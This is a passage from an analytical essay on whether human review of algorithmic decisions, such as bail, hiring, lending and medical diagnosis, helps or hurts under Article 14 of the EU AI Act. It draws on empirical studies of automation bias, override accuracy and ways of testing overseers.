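A person reviewing a loan applicant's score can check the inputs and look for anything unusual about the applicant without knowing why the pattern holds, and only the input check takes longer as the data grow. But neither check confirms the pattern. If the inputs are right and nothing about the applicant is unusual, the reviewer has no independent grounds for judging the score and has to rely on how well the model predicted past loans. The claim that people cannot verify the pattern is therefore largely true for forecasts about one person, but false for diagnoses that somebody can test.

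### Whether a model people can follow predicts worse

The claim about simpler models assumes that simplicity reduces accuracy. Wallace and Castro wrote that algorithms designed to be more transparent tend to be less accurate, because each added variable and link makes a model harder to follow. The Center for Data Innovation (2019) repeated the point to the US Federal Trade Commission, arguing that algorithms process large amounts of data better than people can because they are complex.

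There is some evidence that human review discards patterns found in large datasets. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) compared how well people and algorithms predicted which defendants would reoffend. The algorithms were more accurate when both had a richer set of risk factors. This is good evidence that extra data help an algorithm, but it does not show that the algorithm has to be complicated.

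*Psychological AI* takes the opposite view. Its main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 variables and that US courts have consulted for over a million defendants. COMPAS predicted no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The paper favours selecting a few variables, fitting a regression and rounding the results, deliberately giving up precision to predict better.

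COMPAS is an imperfect test case, however. Its formula is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is complex or just long. When Lin and colleagues repeated the original experiment, people matched the algorithm under similar conditions. They did much worse than the algorithm when they were not told after each answer whether they had been right, and judges and loan officers are not told this either.

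Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large US city. The city's risk score adds up points for facts such as age and earlier arrests, so a judge could work it out on paper. The score was about as accurate as gradient-boosted decision trees, a much more complex method that combines many small decision trees, so the city lost almost no accuracy by using a model that people could follow.

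This may not hold for every kind of data. A complex model may add little when a couple of dozen well-chosen facts contain most of the information, but no short rule may exist for medical images or raw card transactions. The bank does not need to settle the general dispute, because it can train a simple and a complex model and compare them on loans not used to train either one.

Even a small difference in accuracy can save a bank money. Suppose the complex model lowers the default rate on 100,000 loans from 4.0% to 3.8%. With 200 fewer defaults at €5,000 each, the bank saves €1 million, or €10 per loan. If an officer's time costs €40 an hour, the simpler model is cheaper only when reviewing the complex model's decisions takes over 15 minutes longer per loan. If officers review only some of the loans, they can spend much longer on each before the simpler model becomes cheaper.

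Human review could therefore push a company towards a worse model if the law required someone to work through all the data for every decision. On its most plausible reading, Article 14 does not require this. Wallace and Castro made their prediction before the GDPR applied, so they could not cite any companies that had switched to such a model.

### Comparing people with algorithms when outcomes are missing

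Finding out whether overrides make decisions worse requires comparing their outcomes with those the system would have achieved, and some of these outcomes tend to be missing. Suppose the bank's officers override 100 decisions, approving 40 applicants the system would have refused and refusing 60 it would have approved. In a few years the bank will know how many of the 40 repaid, but it will never know how many of the 60 would have repaid, because it did not lend to them.

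Researchers call this the selective label problem. The repayment rate of approved applicants with the same score may be a poor estimate for the 60 refused applicants, because the officers may have had good reasons for refusing them that are not in the data.

The best-known studies address the problem by using bail decisions. US judges decide whether to release defendants before trial and are supposed to consider the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a crime. Nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But judges differ in strictness, and some courts assign cases more or less at random, so each judge there sees a similar mix of defendants.

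In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court or commit a new offence. A strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 14 of those released do, a rate of 17.5%. An algorithm then selects ten of the lenient judge's 90 for jail. If six of the ten were among the 18, that leaves 12 failures in 80 releases, or 15%. The algorithm has a lower failure rate than the strict judge at the same release rate, and the outcomes are all known because the lenient judge released all 80 defendants.

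Without some such device, the data can be almost useless. Angelova and colleagues calculated what share of their judges did worse than the algorithm under two extreme assumptions, that every jailed defendant would have behaved well or that every one would have misbehaved. The answer could be anything from 0% to 98%. (A bank that lets officers pick their own files would be in the same position. It could assign the files at random instead.)

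*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the differences between judges to simulate bail decisions by a machine-learning algorithm. In the simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, adds that "crime" here mostly meant failing to appear. According to the review, the judges' main weakness was that they released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%, and gave too much weight to the current charge.

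This is strong evidence that large datasets contain patterns that experienced people miss, but weaker evidence against human review, because it compares the algorithm with judges who had not seen its predictions.

### Judges and hiring managers who overrule a score

Angelova and colleagues studied how 62 judges reviewed an algorithm's recommendations in 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report with the risk score and a recommendation, which they could overrule for any reason. They overrode 18% of the recommendations, jailing 12% of the defendants recommended for release and releasing 54% of those recommended for jail.

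On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm were no more experienced than the other judges, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

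Even so, judges let 82% of the algorithm's recommendations stand, so most of what it had found survived review. The recommendations also changed judges' decisions, with the release rate dropping by nearly 14 percentage points where the score crossed the line from "release" to "detain". Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found a similar effect in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Review lost some of the pattern's value, by an amount that varied from judge to judge, but did not discard the pattern entirely.

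The evidence from hiring is similar. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses records from 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, based on answers that had predicted performance in the past. People hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer, which matters because half the workers in these jobs leave within about three months, several weeks of which are paid training.

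Managers could hire whom they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired, for example, a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6–7% less time. If the managers had been using relevant information that the test missed, their exceptions should have turned out well. But green applicants whom they passed over and hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red ones they had hired first. In the six companies that measured output, the exceptions were not noticeably more productive either.

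The study was observational and did not assign managers different amounts of freedom. Its records also omit job offers, so a manager whose green candidates all declined would appear to have ignored the test. The result still held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation. Hoffman and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to skilled or complex work, where a manager's judgement may be worth more.

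### Broken legs and wrong inputs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic case for overruling a formula in 1954. An equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The equation was good, but it had no variable for broken legs, so it would be silly to stick to it.

The best 10% of the judges used the facts in the algorithm much as the other judges did, and their advantage seems to have come from making good use of information it lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance than the other judges to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The weaker judges had access to the same kind of information but used it badly. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and attached more importance to race. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants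 after hearing about a serious violent crime by another defendant on release.

A fact that the model lacks justifies an override only if it is relevant to the outcome, and most people in that court were poor judges of whether it was. A bank could have its officers record the fact behind each override and later check which of those facts predicted repayment.

People can also help when the model has the right variables but the wrong values. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 11,802 reports to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county had introduced a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 to help hotline staff decide whether to investigate. If the score for the risk that a child would be placed in care was high enough, staff had to investigate unless a supervisor approved declining. The county later discovered that a glitch had given the tool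 wrong inputs, often zeros, so staff had seen some incorrect scores.

The staff used more than the displayed score to decide which reports to investigate. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were usually right to investigate the underestimated cases. After the investigation, the agency offered services in more than half of them, compared with 15% of the rest. Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake.

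De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result partly to the staff's access to the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They did not have to understand the statistical pattern. But the study looked back at an unplanned failure, so it cannot separate the effect of access from that of experience. New staff who have only worked with a score might do worse.

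### Field evidence from 2025 and 2026

These studies are getting old. The records from Allegheny County end in 2017, and those on the 62 judges end in March 2020. The tools were risk scores much simpler than the AI systems of 2026. More recent field research has found more mixed results.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024; journal version 2025), developed a way to compare a person alone, a person with AI and AI alone when the law lets only the person decide. They applied it to the first randomised trial of a risk assessment in real court decisions, which covered 1,891 cases. *Man and machine* reports that judges who saw the assessment followed it about 70% of the time and that their error rates did not change significantly. The tool alone would have made more errors than the judges, mainly by being too harsh.

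That is close to the opposite of what Angelova and colleagues found. The difference may come from the tools, as *Man and machine* cautions that such comparisons may reflect the quality of the particular tool. The review also describes a 2024 reanalysis of the Kleinberg data, in which the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions where judges make such errors improved the results. Whether letting it make every decision would help depended on what policymakers wanted.

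The most encouraging result for human review comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which some staff could see an algorithm's risk assessment while allocating investigations. They report in the February 2026 version that access to the tool cut hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% and reduced the monitoring of Black children. Notes from staff discussions suggest that the tool let staff concentrate on information it did not cover. Grimon and Mills also calculated, using a simulation, that staff and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. The trial did not test this directly because no group left the decision to the algorithm.

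Overrides can also have causes unrelated to the merits of the case. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) analysed homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to an emergency shelter or to scarce transitional housing. Overrides shifted towards whichever service had newly available places, and were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. Some of this is sensible, since a family can't move into housing that is full, and the Monday peak may reflect staffing. Pokharel and colleagues inferred the standard rule from past decisions, so some of the decisions they counted as overrides may have followed a rule they missed.

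Better AI may reduce the number of cases in which a human reviewer knows a relevant fact that the system lacks. *Man and machine* raises the possibility that language models could draw on free text such as clinical reports. Similarly, if a bank's system can read the contract for an applicant's new job, the loan officer no longer has an advantage from knowing about the job, though she still has one from anything she learns by telephone.

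### A real pattern that misleads

A pattern that predicts well is not always worth keeping, though the discussion so far has judged patterns only by accuracy. In an example with invented figures, a bank has 10,000 loan applicants, half of them women. Its credit-scoring model has learned from past loans that people with a gap in their salary payments default more often, but the data do not include the reason for the gap.

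| Applicants | Number | Women among them | Would default | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap because of parental leave | 700 | 630 | 14 | 2% |
| Gap because of job loss | 300 | 150 | 48 | 16% |
| All with a gap | 1,000 | 780 | 62 | 6.2% |
| No gap | 9,000 | 4,220 | 270 | 3% |

People with a salary gap do default about twice as often as people without one. If the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 5%, it refuses all 1,000, even though 700 of them are safer borrowers than the people it accepts. The bank uses the gap as a proxy, or stand-in, for losing a job, but in most of these cases the gap indicates a new baby.

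The rule is probably also unlawful. Under it, the bank refuses 15.6% of the women and 4.4% of the men. EU law on access to goods and services prohibits a neutral-looking criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim, but the bank would struggle to show that refusing 700 parents was necessary, because it could ask why the salary stopped.

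Once the bank asks applicants the reason for a gap, it can refuse the 300 who lost their jobs and lend to the 700 parents, 14 of whom will default. The remedy for the bad pattern here is more data, which seems consistent with Wallace and Castro's position. But the model would not have found this remedy by itself. As long as the bank refuses everyone with a gap, it gets no new repayment records from parents that could correct the model.

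A score can also predict the wrong thing accurately. The Allegheny tool estimated whether a child would be placed in care and whether someone would call the hotline about the child again. But a family with watchful neighbours may be reported more often than one that treats its children worse. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for healthcare, includes the question of whether using a model might perpetuate disparities even if its predictions are accurate across groups.

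### Errors that only many decisions reveal

An officer who opened one refused mother's file would see a gap in her salary and a low score, and might well agree with the refusal. The mistake becomes obvious through aggregate monitoring, when a colleague sorts all 10,000 decisions by sex, and here the size of the dataset helps the overseer.

The same method can test a pattern that nobody understands. If one borrower with a predicted risk of 4% defaults, that is almost no evidence about the model. Among 1,000 such borrowers, about 40 should default, and the number will usually fall between 28 and 52. If 70 default, something is wrong with the score, even if no one yet knows what. A score that passes this test at every level of risk is well calibrated. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), a law review article, ends by raising the idea of a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Enforcing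 such a right would require data on many people, because one person's file can't show whether a score is well calibrated.

Hotline staff in Allegheny County compensated for many of the tool's wrong scores, but only one report at a time. To measure the glitch behind those scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the inputs for all the records and compared them with the values the tool had used at the time. This showed which variables were wrong and how often, and that some database queries had been returning zeros. An engineer can repair that fault, but overriding one wrong score does not correct the next.

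Analysts can partly account for outcomes that nobody observes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, developed a way to measure discrimination by a bail algorithm without knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Like the studies of judges, this method requires many cases, assigned to decision-makers at least partly by chance.

Comparing a model's predictions with results costs almost the same however complex the model is, because the analyst does not need to follow the steps in between. This largely removes the "tax" on sophisticated models. The Commission's estimate of a tenth of a data scientist's post looked far too low for reading files, but it is at least plausible for a monthly check of this kind.

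Aggregate monitoring also has gaps. It protects small groups less because it needs many cases to detect a change. If refusals of self-employed applicants jump from 20% to 40%, the bank can be fairly sure of the change after 50 applications, but not after five. The bank also has to record the characteristic it wants to compare, and few lenders know their applicants' ethnicity. Some errors take much longer to detect than others. Refusal rates can reveal a broken data feed the same day, while a rise in defaults may take a year or more to show.

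Correcting the model does not help the parents the bank has already refused. The bank does not know which of the 1,000 applicants they are, but it can list everyone it refused because of a salary gap and write to them. An officer then has to reopen the files one at a time.

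## Whether overseers catch the system's errors

Reopening the files helps the refused parents only if the officer notices what went wrong. The fifth premise of the efficiency argument is that the drawbacks of oversight outweigh its benefits, and much of the potential benefit depends on people catching the system's errors. Experiments on whether they do are mostly discouraging, although the results vary a lot with the task and the working conditions.

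### Trusting the system too much or too little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, or relying too much on an automated system, makes people discount information that contradicts the system. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between the commission errors this bias leads to, in which someone follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and the omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them.

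Suppose the scorer recommends refusing an applicant because it misread her income as €300 a month, when the payslip in the file shows €3,000. An officer who confirms the refusal commits the first error. An officer commits the second error by approving a loan without looking at a forged payslip that raised no alert.

An officer can also overrule a correct score because of what psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this as trusting an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

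All three errors count when working out whether review helps. Take an officer who catches 40% of the system's wrong decisions and overturns 2% of its right ones. For 1,000 decisions, the result depends heavily on how good the system was to begin with:

| Wrong decisions by the system | Errors the officer corrects | Right decisions she spoils | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
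| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

The same officer's review improves decisions in the first row, barely improves them in the second and makes them worse in the third. The table treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the system improves, she has to become more reluctant to overrule it, or her review will make the decisions worse.

### When people and AI do better together

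*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares people alone, AI alone and the two together, and expresses differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

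The losses came from tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27), as a loan officer does. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The result depended even more on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54).

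In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. When classifying pictures of birds in the same experiment, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine.

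This supports the efficiency argument and fits the studies of bail and hiring in which most overrides led to worse results. If the bank's scoring system predicts repayment better than its officers do, having them confirm every score will probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

The result has limits. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the whole decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, and the average effect in those was positive but very uncertain. Effects also varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that laboratory tasks may not resemble the way organisations use AI. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether an overseer would notice a rare, serious failure, which is closer to what Article 14 requires.

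### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment closer to the bank's situation. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to lend to or hire.

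The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well. A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The professionals knew which kind they had, and those with the generic AI had read that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

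Participants followed the two systems equally often, but did not follow either very often. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendation.

Yet the advice shifted their choices. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

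Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the overseers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, meaning that they rejected a good deal of useful advice. But the overseers also let some of the discrimination through, so the distinction may not matter much to an applicant.

The experiment simplified oversight. Participants saw a handful of traits in a table, with no file to open, and only a few euros were at stake. The follow-up interviews with 13 participants are perhaps more worrying for a bank, because participants put the company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the system.

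### Doctors and programmers checking newer AI

Language models write fluent explanations, so their mistakes can be harder to spot than a wrong number. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this as a plausible concern, and several recent trials offer relevant evidence.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

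Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three sabotaged cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, around 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The comparison group received correct advice, so the trial shows that wrong advice is worse than correct advice, but it can't show that the doctors would have done better with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured how they did without AI. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, and incorrect advice pushed their accuracy below what they achieved unaided.

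Experienced overseers catch more of a system's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, and a hospital would presumably not keep a tool with that error rate.

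Those doctors were shown wrong advice. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to omission errors. In the study, 36 people each completed six tasks overseeing an AI agent writing Python code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a hidden defect, for instance in an unusual case that the check did not cover. Participants had been told that passing did not guarantee correct code.

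They readily noticed the visible failures, but fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking overseers how sure they are would not have revealed the problem.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants fixed 28% in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, though practice may explain part of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. I wouldn't base staffing decisions on numbers this small.

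*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, provides some evidence on the other side. It found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying, though it does not show whether they would have caught a mistake.

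### Approval in seconds

In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates the benefit of simply taking longer, though a person must still open a file to find an error in it.

A well-known example of rushed review comes from the American health insurer Cigna, which used a system called PxDx to compare treatments with diagnosis codes. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports the main finding of an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, which was that Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 and its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

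At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, or about fourteen working days for one doctor. At six minutes each, they would take 30,000 hours. If the figures are right, the doctors' signatures cost Cigna almost nothing and can hardly have protected anyone.

Cigna disputes the account and called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a statement carried by InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, it described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment and uses neither AI nor an algorithm. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit go ahead, but no court has decided whether the allegations are true. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that they were still taking depositions in August 2026, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

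The case matters for Article 14 even if PxDx is as simple as Cigna says, because the pressure comes from the volume of work, not the type of software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records between 2016 and 2019, also had human reviewers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that many employees processed debt notices without proper review because management set targets for the number of notices, not their accuracy.

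A bank that requires a signature on all 5,000 applications a day but hires too few officers is heading for the same result. It would pay for review and lose most of the benefit. Seven officers with time to read 400 files might well catch more errors than 84 officers without time to read the files they sign.

### Whether overseers lose their skill

Overseers' attention can fade within an afternoon, while their skill declines more slowly and its loss is harder to measure. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty that arises when an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine.

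The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies this to AI. People keep their judgement by practising, but the system now does the work that gave them practice. A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years, without drafting any, may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The article proposes that overseers regularly work without the system, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. However, it argues from how skills work in general and does not follow any group of overseers over time.

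In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) draws on his own experiments, in which assistants that gave direct answers, rather than helping people think a problem through, led to greater reliance over time. When such an assistant later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. This is evidence that people became less vigilant, not that they could no longer do the task, and their vigilance may return after a shock.

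*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* treats loss of skill among doctors as a long-term risk, not a direct consequence of using AI. That seems about right for the bank too. Like the hotline staff in Allegheny County who compensated for wrong scores, its current loan officers learned their work before they had scores to consult. An officer who joins in 2035 may never have judged an application without seeing a score first.

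Maintaining officers' skill at assessing files without the score need not cost much. If they assessed one in twenty of their 400 daily files this way, and spent ten extra minutes on each, it would add a little over three hours of work a day in total, at a cost of about €133. The bank would also learn how well its officers perform unaided, which, according to the meta-analysis, largely determines whether combining them with the scorer helps.

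### Green's case against relying on oversight

If people are often poor at catching errors, a rule that relies on them may be worse than no rule. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found mostly unsupported their assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that relying on this assumption makes governments feel safe adopting faulty or controversial algorithms, and lets both the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the harm.

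Suppose the bank's scorer is unreliable for self-employed applicants. If there were no human overseer, someone would have to ask whether the bank should use it for them at all. Because an officer reviews every refusal, the bank can cite that review instead of addressing the question. The review doesn't make the scorer more reliable, and the officer has little chance of noticing the problem when seeing one file at a time.

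Green wants to move the burden to the institution, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm, and to show evidence that the oversight it proposes actually works. The public would then have a chance to review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. (The second stage suits a welfare office better than a private lender.)

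Critics of Article 14 could cite Green's argument that people miss an algorithm's errors. But Green concludes that if oversight fails, governments should be slower to use the algorithm, while on the efficiency argument they should use it without the overseer. Evidence that people miss errors is not enough to decide between these conclusions, because the choice depends on how good the algorithm is and how its remaining errors affect people.

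His second objection also has less force against the AI Act than against a policy that relies on oversight alone, because the Act treats oversight as a backstop to its requirements on accuracy and data quality. The objection still applies to the evidence that oversight works. The bank must describe its oversight in its fundamental rights assessment, but that description does not prove that officers catch errors.

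### Bad workers or bad working conditions

One reply to Green is that most of these overseers had a task they could not do well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people checked an AI system that graded student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

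Faas and colleagues conclude that designers should treat oversight as a job, with clear responsibilities, insight into the system and contact with colleagues. The workshops collected twelve people's impressions and were not meant to measure whether such a job would improve grading, so they don't show that it would.

A randomised trial gives firmer support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1. Its recommendations for three of the cases contained serious, deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case, supplied by three other language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (confidence interval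 1.4 to 13.9).

Changing the screen can therefore reduce some of the harm from automation bias. The help came from more AI, which slightly complicates the case for human oversight, but the doctors still made the diagnosis, and the light showed them where to look. The light would help less with mistakes that all the models share.

Some sensible-sounding measures don't work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference on average. The EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations were particularly damaging when they came with easily understood explanations. Training results are also mixed. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more radiological training were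 much less prone to automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had been trained about AI, and wrong advice still misled them. The radiology study was small, but if the difference between the two kinds of training is real, a bank should make sure its officers understand lending before it trains them about AI.

Better working conditions therefore answer part of the objection, but they do not justify a rule that counts review by any officer, on any screen, as oversight.

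### Testing overseers and what it costs

Both sides of this dispute could agree to test whether overseers catch errors. Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief that organisations should use human overseers only where there is evidence that they prevent harm in the given case. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written before the AI Act was final, called for randomised trials of oversight as part of the assessment that high-risk systems undergo before sale. It argued that nobody should use a system in its existing form if it turned out to have biases that overseers could not prevent.

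*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of options, with a checklist at one end. An auditor ticks off whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. A checklist is quick and cheap enough for small firms to manage, but the Cigna doctors ProPublica described might have passed it.

Experiments are at the other end of the range. Overseers work with the system for a set time, and researchers count how many faulty outputs the overseers detect and how many sound ones they wrongly override. In a more ambitious version, researchers also compare different screens or working arrangements. These tests measure what matters under the law, but they need specialists, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance whether to do so after each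 software update or when staff change. The paper suggests combining the two methods, with an experiment only where the checklist leaves doubt.

It gives no prices, but we can roughly estimate the bank's costs. Suppose 20 officers each review 100 old applications, ten of which the bank's analysts have altered so that the score is wrong. At six minutes a file and €40 an hour, the reviews take 200 hours and cost €8,000 in officers' time, not counting the cost of designing the test. With 200 errors in total, a measured catch rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, or somewhat more because officers differ. Comparing two screen designs would require a second group of officers and another €8,000, and would reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more.

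One file in ten contains an error, and officers who notice this will be more alert than in their ordinary work. At a realistic rate of one in a hundred, the bank would need 20,000 files to include 200 errors, and the cost of the officers' time would rise to €80,000.

Airports have found a way round this. The software that shows security staff X-ray images of luggage occasionally inserts a picture of a fictional weapon, and then tells them whether they spotted it. The EDPS recommends the idea for overseers of automated decisions. A lender with 5,000 reviews a day could slip in 50 invented applications, at about 1% of its labour cost, or €235 a day. Within a week it would have more than 200 test cases under real conditions, and its officers would have a reason to keep looking. (It would have to make sure that no invented applicant received a loan.)

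Some failures are hard to test this way. Analysts can plant a wrong income because everyone agrees what the right one is, but it is harder to plant an unfair refusal when people disagree about what is fair. Spatola adds that tests should come after overseers have used a system for a while, since they may do well in the first week and badly in the tenth.

### The duty to keep overseers aware

To address automation bias, the AI Act requires only that providers enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found no reason in the legislative history for naming only this one.

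Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between who has the duty to address automation bias and who can reduce it. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, here the software company, which controls the screen and the instructions. But the bias also depends on workload, training, tiredness and whether anyone holds the officer accountable, which are up to the bank. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the bank has a matching duty under Article 26, because it must give overseers the necessary competence, training and support. This is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention the bias.

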